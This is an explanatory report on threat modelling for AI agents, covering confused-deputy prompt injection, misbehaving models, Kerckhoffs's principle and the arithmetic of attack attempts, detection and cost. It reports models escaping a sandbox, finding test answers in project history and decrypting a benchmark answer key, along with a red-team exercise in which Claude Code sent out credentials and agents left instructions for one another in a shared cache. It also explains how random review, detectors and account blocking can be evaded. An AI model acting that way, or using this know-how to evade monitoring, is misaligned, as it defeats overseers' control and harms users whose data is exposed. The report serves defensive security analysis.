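An email assistant is a deputy in this sense. It can read its user's whole mailbox and send messages, and some of the mail it reads comes from strangers. If a stranger's message causes it to forward last month's contracts, the mail server receives a valid request from the user's account and carries it out.

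Capabilities solve only part of this problem. The compiler's programmers knew which authority each line of code should use. In an agent, the model makes that choice as it runs, based on text that mixes the user's wishes with a stranger's, so it may use the user's capability to do what the stranger wants. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool that the stranger shouldn't have. This would make assistants much less useful, because people want them largely to act on messages from others.

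The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes another way permissions can be too broad, in which an agent's authority specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. It recommends tying each action to a particular person and resource, and ensuring that authority can only narrow when one agent passes work to another.

### Misled models and misbehaving models

With a confused deputy, the harm starts with an outsider, but a model can also break the policy when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic lists this as a risk separate from outside attackers and misuse by the user. It reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better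 at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

An outsider has to get text in front of the model and, to steal data, also needs a way to get the data out. The threat model therefore includes the channels for doing both, some of which the team can close. Schneider's final check does this by forbidding the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one session. A session where the model reads only files its user wrote carries little risk of injection.

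The same session is no safer if the model misbehaves without outside prompting, because the adversary is then inside the system from the start. It has all of the model's skill and access to everything the model has read, including the tool descriptions and any credentials in its context. It may have written both the code and the explanation that the human reviewer relies on. Copies of one model can also fail in the same way, so a team should take seriously the test in which all the untrusted parts are hostile at once.

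The two cases can combine. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed the recipients' behaviour. The misbehaviour of one agent therefore acted as a prompt injection on another. A backdoor also combines the two cases, because an outsider plants it but the model may behave normally for months before something triggers it.

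A check outside the model doesn't need to tell these cases apart. Anthropic notes that if a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whatever the cause. But the check stops only what the policy forbids, so a misbehaving model could still deliberately do bad work within its permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves deceptive behaviour within models outside its scope. Some oversight schemes label models "trusted" or "untrusted" by how likely each is to misbehave deliberately, which in this report's terms is a judgement about trustworthiness.

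### The objection that robust models are enough

Many developers put most of their effort into making the model itself resist attack, for good reasons. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* grants that such defences can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, while outside controls take engineering time and make the system slower and less useful. In one benchmark that Anthropic cites, attackers succeeded against its Opus 4.7 model in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Models can also take meaning into account, whereas a fixed rule can't easily express "don't share anything sensitive" because what is sensitive depends on the situation.

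The paper replies that ordinary language often leaves open what the user has authorised. For example, a request to "clean up the old files" doesn't specify which files the model may delete, and a model that resists attackers still lacks that information.

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for a conflict with the user's intentions had nothing to detect, because the instructions came from the authorised user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same. Blocking the outgoing request, or running Claude in a sandbox without access to the credentials, would have stopped the theft.

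Robustness still matters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that models interpret requests and plan the work while a separate mechanism authorises the actions. The weak point is the policy, because someone has to turn a user's loosely worded requests into exact rules, which the paper calls an unsolved problem. If developers have a model write the rules and enforce whatever it produces, they put a model back into the trusted computing base (TCB).

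### The objection that no boundary is enough

Other critics doubt the boundary itself, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a flaw in whatever confines it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to leave no doubt that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer that many companies use as a sandbox, can't hold a modern agent with hacking skills. According to the tester, such a machine exposes too much to attack, and even adding a display exposes more.

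*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 to a shared package service that broke complete mediation and other established principles. It argues that the incident shows the builders applied these principles incompletely, not that containment is impossible. This is a reasonable account of one failure but a weaker general defence of containment, because almost any escape looks afterwards like a request that somebody forgot to check.

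The paper also argues that engineers can improve an explicit policy in a way they can't improve a model. They can read and analyse its rules, and if they narrow the set of permitted actions, everything that was forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining a model gives no such assurance. But the argument assumes that the enforcement works correctly, which the critics doubt.

Still, the objection is not a reason to trust the model. Without the boundary, the company would depend entirely on the behaviour of the agent that the critics consider too dangerous to contain. The tester's complaint about the virtual machine is a case for a boundary with a much smaller attack surface. If nobody can build one good enough for the assets at stake, the team can keep those assets away from the agent or not use the agent. David C gives similar advice for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt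 injection. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model because it judged that the model could do too much damage.

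## Deciding how much the adversary knows

With the model outside the trusted computing base, the secrecy of the company's source code depends on the trusted parts, including the policy checker and the sandbox. An attacker who has read the checker's rules can search them for a gap instead of guessing. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. This practice comes from military telegraphy, and it is harder to apply to an AI system because it is often unclear what counts as the key.

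### Kerckhoffs's requirement

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out the assumption in *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883). A few people writing to each other for a short time can use almost any ingenious scheme, he thought, but an army's commanders need one that will serve indefinitely, because they can't agree on a new one in the field. He listed six requirements for such a system:

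1. It must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

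Engineers now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. By "secrecy", Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the system's material parts, such as tables, code books and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. He therefore allowed for the enemy having everything an army has to print, build or hand out.

Kerckhoffs was criticising the code dictionary that the French army then used. Anyone who captured a copy could use it, so even if no clerk was corrupt, the risk grew as more officers carried copies into battle. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy. He also expected officers who had learned to break ciphers to make fewer of the mistakes that give keys away.

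Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* notes that people who cite Kerckhoffs's principle often forget the clause about changing the key. The principle is much less useful without that clause, because a key that can't be replaced is as permanent a liability as a captured code book.

### Shannon's maxim and open design

The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the assumption an exact form. Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defines a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key. If the correspondents choose key *i*, the message *M* becomes the cryptogram *E*, and the recipient reverses the step:

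E = TᵢM and M = Tᵢ⁻¹E

Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system", is engineers' shorthand for the assumption that the enemy knows every possible transformation and the probability of each key, but not which key the correspondents chose. Under this assumption, a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, however strange its transformation looks.

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. That rule is the design, and the key is the particular substitution, one of about 4 × 10²⁶. An enemy who knows the design still faces all of those possibilities, yet the cipher is weak. Shannon estimated that 15 letters of ciphertext fit many English messages, but that about 50 usually fit only one. Keeping the key secret is therefore not enough if an enemy can work it out from the system's output.

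Shannon expected the objection that a real enemy often doesn't know which system the sender used. He replied that the analyst can treat the choice of system as part of the key. If the sender may have used any of three ciphers with equal probability, the enemy's uncertainty grows by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is negligible beside the 128 random bits of a modern key. If the system is so new that the enemy can't list it as a possibility, Shannon still assumed that the enemy knows it. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will eventually find out the system.

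Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made open design one of eight principles for protecting computers. A mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that some people used to military security disagreed. They accepted that a mechanism must not depend on ignorance but would still have kept its design secret, because secrecy may make breaking in harder and, especially, increase the risk of detection.

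The dissent is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which is about what a designer should assume. A company can follow the principle and still keep its checker's source code private, as long as publishing that code would not break the policy.

### Testing the reasons

Engineers often cite the assumption as a single rule, but several arguments support it, and they don't all apply to every system.

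The most familiar reason to assume the adversary knows the design is that designs leak and are hard to replace, whereas keys are easy to replace. Saltzer and Schroeder limit the claim about leaking to widely distributed systems, so it fits an agent framework that thousands of companies download better than a checker that runs on one company's server. Ease of replacement matters in both cases, because a new key may take minutes and a new design months. But the team has to be able to change the key in practice. Kerckhoffs called this ability essential, but also a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through the upsets of a long campaign.

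Insiders are another reason to assume the adversary knows the design. Employees, contractors and suppliers learn it through their work and still know it after they leave. The assumption does not protect against every insider, because one who also holds the key can defeat an open design as easily as a secret one. A misbehaving AI agent is also an insider, and it can read the harness's source code if that code is in the project it works on.

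An attacker who knows the design can ignore that knowledge, so with equal access and resources, their best attack is at least as good as that of an attacker who doesn't know it. A proof that the system resists the informed attacker therefore covers both, but a test result does not, because testers may miss the best attack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people writing prompts by hand still found worse failures in language models than automated methods did. If an automated attack fails even with the model's weights, a patient attacker without them may still succeed by writing prompts by hand.

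Secrecy is also hard to measure. Anyone can calculate that a 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but no similar calculation gives the strength of a secret design, which depends on things like how many former employees remember it. A company could estimate how long its earlier designs stayed secret, but the number of people trying to learn a design can jump for reasons unrelated to the design. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, gives an example. In the early 1990s, Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable energy into breaking the system.

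The last argument is that open designs get reviewed, but an example from Ross Anderson shows how uncertain this is. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years. Manuals for some of them were available online, but few people outside the payment industry looked. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, which left the technology largely ineffective. Anderson thinks assurance depends on how much scrutiny a component actually gets, not how much it could get. Publishing a design allows review but doesn't ensure it, and a company can also have an unpublished design reviewed by hiring testers.

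The arguments from replacement and from the informed attacker matter most for AI systems. They hold even for software that one company runs on one server and no outsider ever reviews.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (settings the developers chose before training). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, and may only be able to send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and may know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

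A single grade is too coarse for a system made of many parts, because an attacker can know one part completely and another not at all. For the coding agent, a team could write the assumptions down like this:

| Adversary | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the harness and the checker's rules | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who files a bug report | Inputs and outputs only, or all the weights if the developer has published them | What the agent's public replies reveal | None |
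| Another customer of the same agent framework | The same | The framework's code, but not this company's rules | None |
| Former developer at the company | Which model it uses, and the system prompt | The rules as they stood on the developer's last day | None, if the company revoked them |
| The model itself | It runs on its weights but normally can't read them | Whatever is in its context, in error messages and in the files it can open | None, if they stay outside the sandbox |

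Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the team designs as if every adversary knew everything in the table except the credentials. The differences between the rows still help the team judge who could attack soonest.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives attackers the architecture and every weight. It often keeps the training data private, so under NIST's wording an attacker with a complete copy of the model may still be only a grey-box attacker. For most purposes, withholding the data hardly helps the defence, because the attacker can rehearse on the copy in private. A company whose agent uses the same model sees nothing in its logs until the finished attack arrives. Publishing the weights does not reveal the company's system prompt, policy or credentials.

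An attacker who has a copy of a model can also change it. Rando and colleagues explain that the strongest attackers in earlier research could read a model's weights but not alter what the model did, because an attacker who could retrain an image classifier could trivially make it misclassify images. With language models, the attacker may only want harmful information, and can get it by fine-tuning (training further) a private copy until it stops refusing. This is a serious problem for a developer whose policy is that nobody may obtain such information from the model. Fine-tuning a private copy doesn't help a thief get the company's source code, because the company's own copy is unchanged.

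Keeping a model closed also has drawbacks for the defence. Rando and colleagues note that developers update many closed models without announcing it, so researchers can't tell whether a weakness is gone or which version they tested. Attackers face the same difficulty when a method stops working, but so do customers who want to check that last month's safety test still applies.

### What plays the part of the key

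Everyone knows which part of a cipher is the key, but an AI system has several secrets, and a team can easily treat one of them as a key even though it lacks the necessary properties. A key must have so many equally likely values that nobody can guess it. Its owner must be able to change it quickly, and the system must not reveal it while answering ordinary requests. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) argues that any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

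A model's weights have too many possible values to guess, but replacing them means training another model, which is slow and expensive. The new model may also share the old one's weaknesses if the developer trains it similarly. The weights also leak slowly through the model's answers, since anyone with enough of those answers can train a second model to imitate it. An attacker can rehearse on the imitation even if its weights differ from the original's. A developer may still have good reason to guard the weights as an asset, but that is different from making another protection, such as the coding agent's checker, depend on their secrecy.

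The model reads its system prompt before every answer, and a user may persuade it to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. The company can rewrite the prompt in minutes, but the same request can extract the new version. Users can also guess parts of it, since companies with similar products tend to give their models similar instructions. A team should therefore assume that users will read the prompt, and keep passwords out of it.

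Suppose a classifier scores each incoming text from 0 to 1,000 for signs of an attack and blocks everything above a secret threshold. The company can change the threshold immediately, but only within a narrow range, because a low setting blocks ordinary work and a high one lets attacks through. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find the threshold by sending a text that scores 500, seeing whether it passes, and halving the remaining range each time. Ten texts are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An attacker without a copy can skip the search and reword the text until a version passes. A 128-bit cryptographic key can't be found by this kind of search, because a wrong guess rules out only one value and doesn't show how close it was.

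Developers measure a model's safety with a hidden test set, which they keep out of its training because a model that has seen the questions can score well without being safe. The method can be public, including how experts write and grade the questions, while the questions stay secret. This is close to Kerckhoffs's division, but the secret is slow to replace, since experts may need weeks to write a new set. Using the test also leaks information. Testing a hosted model sends the questions to the company that runs it, and developers can learn a little from each score about which changes raise it. The model itself can also be the adversary. Anthropic reported a case in which a model identified the benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answer key.

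Keeping the grading method secret has a similar weakness. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the same language model that the evaluators use as their judge, and blocks everything that model classifies as unsafe. The defence then gets a perfect score by definition, even where the judge is wrong.

Credentials such as access tokens and cryptographic keys make good secrets. They can be long and random, the company can revoke them in moments, and the model can't reveal one that never enters its context. But a team can easily undermine their secrecy by leaving copies in places such as logs, and if developers have copied a token into forty scripts, nobody can change it quickly. Kerckhoffs's demand that correspondents manage without written notes applies almost word for word.

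A random draw can also serve as a key. Suppose the company reads one in ten of the agent's sessions in full, picking them at random after they finish. Even an agent that knows this rule can't tell which sessions a person will read. Shannon compared his own assumption to the one in game theory that the opponent finds out a player's strategy, and a strategy can include chance. The company never needs to replace this key because each draw is new. However, random reading detects misbehaviour more than it prevents it. If an agent misbehaves in five sessions, the probability that none of them is read is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

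For the coding agent, this means that the only secrets the policy should depend on are the credentials and any random draws. The team can keep other secrets but has to assume that the attacker will learn them.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle whether a company should publish its design. Many programmers believe that publication improves security because more people find the bugs. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson argued that, under stated conditions, publication makes no difference to security.

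His argument starts from a model of software testing. Testers find the easy bugs first, and each remaining bug takes longer to find. After a long period of testing, the rate at which further tests expose security failures is roughly

E ≈ K/t

where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Ten times as much testing makes failures only ten times rarer.

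Now suppose the company withholds the source code from everyone who looks for bugs, which makes each bug λ times harder to find. Testers who work for *t* hours accomplish only *t*/λ hours' worth of testing. They leave behind more bugs, and someone with the source code would meet failures at the rate λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have the source code either and works λ times more slowly:

(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

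The two effects cancel. With λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, the testers do the equivalent of 2,000 hours' work, and an attacker who is also five times slower needs as long as before to find a flaw.

Closing the code does help if only the attacker has to work without it. The failure rate is then λ times lower, at K/(λt). Ross Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear for a commercial product, because the few insiders who test with the source code do far less testing in total than the tens of thousands of outsiders who try early versions without it. A company that writes a policy checker for its own use doesn't have those outside testers. Its own staff may do nearly all the testing, so keeping the code private could favour the defence.

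The equivalence requires many independent bugs, random discovery and immediate repair. Ross Anderson valued the result mainly because it directs attention to how real systems violate these conditions. Repair is often slow, and he cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them. Bugs can also be related, as they were in the PIN processors, where one published attack led to many others.

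Those conditions suit a large agent framework better than a checker or a model. A checker of a few hundred lines has too few bugs for the statistics to work. Programmers can't remove a model's susceptibility to prompt injection by deleting separate bugs one by one, and a trick that works on one task often works on others. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that publishing a model's weights is neutral for security.

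Ross Anderson also describes an advantage that attackers have whether the code is open or closed. His example is a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours would find about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that these include the one the attacker found is about 0.1%.

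Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, approached the question from a legal perspective. Computer security experts say that there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire attributed the conflict between these slogans to the two groups' different assumptions. His model rates the relevant factors as high or low without assigning them numbers. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack, which he called *L*.

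Secrecy helps a defence more when the adversary can't learn from failed attempts and try again. Keeping a silent alarm secret helps a great deal, because a burglar who doesn't know about it may learn of it only on being arrested, too late to use the knowledge. Someone probing a hosted classifier can learn from each refusal and try again from another account, so keeping the classifier's threshold secret helps little unless the company limits how much each answer reveals.

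Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's conclusion that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. This is a good objection to relying on a secret design, because the owner may keep counting on the secrecy long after a thief has copied the design. A thief can also copy keys unnoticed, but a company can change its keys every week without knowing whether anyone has stolen them.

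Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), separated the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition. A company that hides its system prompt may be hiding it from rivals rather than from attackers. That is a legitimate reason, but it doesn't justify listing the secrecy as a protection in the company's threat model.

### Attackers nobody meets

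Some researchers have complained that attackers as informed as those in machine-learning papers hardly exist. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that much of the field studied attackers who could make only tiny changes to an image, without showing that any real attacker had to obey that limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) argues that real attackers usually get by with simpler methods. A gradient shows how to adjust each part of an input to push a model toward a chosen output, and calculating it directly requires white-box access.

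Gilmer and colleagues criticised threat models in which the attacker knew a lot but could do too little, so their argument supports giving the attacker more freedom, not less knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues had a stronger case against spending the whole defence budget on white-box attacks while simple ones still work. But attackers' usual methods are weak evidence of what they could do if the simple ones stopped working. White-box access is also now common, since anyone can download a model with published weights and compute its gradients.

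In partial reply, Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for studying an attack, to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding, and they want each paper to say which it has. The limit on how much an attacker may change an image is artificial, but it gave researchers an exact problem on which to compare defences. That problem remained largely unsolved after a decade, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving vaguer problems if researchers can't solve exact ones. A company's threat model is meant to expose real weaknesses. It should include the informed attacker because the company may meet one, whether or not that assumption is convenient for laboratory research.

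### Obscurity as delay

Keeping a design secret can still delay an adversary. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a military cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, because orders in the field lose their importance after that. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. The delay also protects only the first message, because once the enemy has worked that one out, it can immediately read every other message sent under the same key.

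The same questions apply when a company wants to count obscurity as delay. The delay helps only if something useful happens before it ends, such as the secret losing its value or the company detecting the attacker's probing and responding. Whoever relies on the delay should also say how long it will last and what evidence supports that figure. Obscurity delayed attacks on the PIN processors for about 20 years, but nobody could have predicted from the first 19 years when the delay would end.

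Above all, the policy must still hold once the adversary learns the design. A team can test this by supposing that someone publishes the whole design, but not the credentials, and asking which clause of the policy would fail. For the coding agent, the company may reasonably keep the checker's rules private, so that an outsider has to probe for them and might set off an alarm. But the people who test the checker should be able to read the rules. If they find a way to get source code out, the company has to fix the checker, even if no outsider has seen the rules.

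## Deciding how many attempts the adversary gets

An adversary who knows a system's whole design may still need many tries to break it. A thief who steals a bank card and gets three guesses at its four-digit PIN has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, but with 10,000 guesses the thief always succeeds. How well the PIN protects the card therefore depends on how many guesses the thief gets.

### The work factor

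A protection's work factor is the effort needed to defeat it, compared with the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate it with a password of four letters, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. At five seconds a guess, someone typing nonstop at a terminal would need 26 days to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought one might consider the password adequate against such an attacker. A computer that tries a million passwords a second would try them all in under half a second.

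The attackers differ in speed and often in where they guess. A system can detect every guess typed at its terminal, and can slow the guesser down or stop answering. It cannot detect attempts made elsewhere, such as guesses against a copied password file or rehearsals on a model's published weights. A limit on attempts therefore restricts only those that have to reach the live system.

Saltzer and Schroeder took the work factor from physical security and warned that it fits computers imperfectly. An attacker can't defeat most computer protections by trying possibilities one by one, and has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programmer's mistake. Nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. The coding agent's policy checker is this kind of protection, because its rules may or may not contain a gap.

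A language model is somewhere in between. Testers can't try every possible prompt, but they can attack the model thousands of times and count the successes. This gives an estimated probability of success per attempt, which a team can use to calculate a rough work factor.

### Attackers classed by people, money and time

Threat models more often describe the attacker's resources than the number of attempts. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

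| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack tools and servers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to the organisation |
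| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades |

RAND had experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company. RAND points out that when many operations are likely, there is a higher chance that at least one succeeds. This matters most in the upper classes, because the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each of 100 operations against the same target had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 99.4%.

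RAND also cautions against judging an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch. Developing a way into a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even an OC1 attacker, the least capable kind, could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. Those methods rely on the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs persistence more than skill.

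The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to name their adversaries. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's safety and security chapter to comply with the AI Act. The chapter requires providers to state a "Security Goal", and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that they must specify the threat actors their protections address. The appropriate protections depend on the goal, according to ALLAI's (2025) analysis of the code, but they include securing unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders.

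A security goal of this kind makes a provider's claim easier to check. But a description of the attacker no longer implies a rough number of attempts, as it once did. Suppose an OC2 attacker, one person with a $10,000 budget, works for four weeks of 40 hours and spends 15 minutes on each attempt. That makes 640 attempts. If an AI agent does the work at 10 cents an attempt, the same budget pays for 100,000, and the attacker is still OC2. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, attributes the change to economics, since an agent can pursue thousands of paths, several at once, and abandon the failures at little cost.

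The classes are still useful for resources an adversary can't get through attempts alone, such as a bribed employee or a tapped cable. For everything else, a threat model must include the number of attempts as a separate entry and define what counts as an attempt. An attempt could be one message, one session or one whole intrusion, as long as the probability of success refers to the same unit.

### Success over many attempts

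Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |
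| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.99% | 63% |

A defence that stops 99.9% of attacks is strong against ten attempts, but against 1,000 it is more likely than not to fail at least once. If the defence becomes ten times better (one column to the right), an attacker can cancel the improvement by making ten times as many attempts (one row down).

A team can also start from the risk it will accept and work back to the number of attempts. If it accepts a 1% chance of a breach and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, it can allow the attacker at most ten attempts.

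The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and real ones seldom are. In an extreme case, one company in 1,000 has a flaw that always lets the attack through and the other 999 are immune. The average success rate is again 0.1%, but repeating the attack 1,000 times on one company is no better than trying it once. More realistically, if half the companies are immune and each attempt on the others has a 0.2% chance of success, then 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen company have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than 63%.

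In general, for a given average *p*, differences between targets lower the chance of ever breaking into a particular one, but they don't protect the whole group. In the extreme case, an attacker who doesn't care which company they rob can try each of the 1,000 companies once and is sure to find the one with the flaw.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success and each failure helps it raise that chance by a hundredth of its current value, so that the second attempt has a 0.101% chance. These small gains compound, and the attacker reaches a 63% chance of at least one success after about 240 attempts instead of 1,000. An agent that keeps notes on what failed could improve in this way, while one that repeats the same prompt benefits only from the randomness in the model's answers.

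### Detection and fresh identities

Attempts are easier to afford when failure has no consequences. Suppose the defender notices each attempt with probability *q* and blocks the attacker for good on noticing one. The attack continues only if an attempt neither succeeds nor attracts notice, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Write *S* for the attacker's chance of succeeding eventually. Either the first attempt succeeds, or the attack continues and the attacker is back at the start:

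S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

Solving for *S* gives

S = p / (p + q − pq)

With *p* at 0.1% and *q* at 1%, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding, however much patience or money they have. The detector misses 99 attempts out of 100, yet it stops about 91% of attackers, because each attempt is ten times as likely to be noticed as to succeed. A team shouldn't discard a mediocre detector because of its miss rate alone.

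Blocking an attacker usually means blocking an account, and the attacker can open another. With *m* identities, each used until the defender blocks it, the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − *S*)ᵐ, which is 85% for 20 identities. Each identity lasts about 91 attempts on average, so the campaign needs at most about 1,800 attempts, which is little work for an agent.

If attempts are not independent, the attacker's chance of success can rise or fall. If the defender recognises that the 20 accounts share a payment card or a style of writing, blocking one blocks them all, and the chance falls back to 9%. Uneven detection helps the attacker. Suppose half of all attack methods have a 2% chance of being detected per attempt and the other half are never detected. The average detection rate is still 1%, but an attacker who has chosen an undetectable method can continue until it works. An attacker who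 picks one method at random and keeps to it has a 52% chance of success with a single identity.

Learning makes detection less effective too, because each blocked account shows the attacker something about what triggers the detector. The defender can slow this learning by waiting before blocking an account, so that the attacker can't tell which act triggered the block. But waiting allows more attempts, and the formula assumes that the attack ends as soon as the defender notices it. If an agent makes 1,000 more attempts before anyone closes the account, its chance of success rises from 9% to 67%.

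Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of a related idea they called compromise recording, which accepts that a protection may fail as long as the owner finds out. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, which a thief can open only by visibly damaging the cabinet. An army that knows the enemy has stolen its plan can make another. A company can replace a stolen credential, but it can't make stolen source code secret again. For the coding agent's first clause, detection counts towards *q* only if it comes before the leak.

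They also mention Hollingsworth's suggestion to secretly build in apparent flaws and monitor them for attempts to exploit them. A modern version is a fake credential that no honest task needs. Any use of it is suspicious, so it raises *q* without hindering ordinary users. It works only while the attacker can't tell it from a real one.

### The cost of a success

An attacker with enough identities will succeed eventually if *p* stays above zero, but may not be able to pay for it. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt and *d* the cost of a new identity. Each attempt costs *c*, and with probability *q* it also uses up an identity. On average the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts for each success, so over a long campaign the cost per success is

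(c + qd) / p

Suppose each attempt takes $25 of a person's time, a new account costs $20, and *p* and *q* are 0.1% and 1% as before. A success then costs (25 + 0.01 × 20)/0.001 = $25,200 on average. If an agent makes the attempts for 10 cents each, the cost falls to $300. The agent therefore makes it profitable to steal company secrets worth $5,000 to a thief, even though the company's defences haven't changed.

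The formula also shows which defences are still worth paying for. With a human attacker, the attempts made up almost all of the expense, so anything that wasted the attacker's time helped. With the agent, two-thirds of the $300 is spent on replacing accounts, so doubling the cost per attempt adds only $100. If the company accepts only accounts that cost $500 to replace, for instance by requiring a verified business, a success costs $5,100.

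As attempts become almost free, the cost per success approaches *qd*/*p*. If *q* or *d* is also close to zero, as with an anonymous service that blocks nobody, almost nothing discourages the attacker.

Dependence affects the cost mainly through reuse. The first success may cost $300, but if the same attack then works on half of other targets, each later success costs about 60 cents. This is RAND's point about marginal cost, and it now applies to attackers with far less money than a state. An attacker may also choose a target with no flaw and waste everything spent on it. When attempts are cheap, the attacker can limit that loss to a few hundred dollars and move on.

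### Feedback between layers

Designers often put several protections in a row so that an attacker has to pass all of them. Suppose there are two layers, and a random attempt has a 1% chance of passing each. If the layers are independent and the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt worked, each attempt has a 1% × 1% = 0.01% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 10,000 attempts on average.

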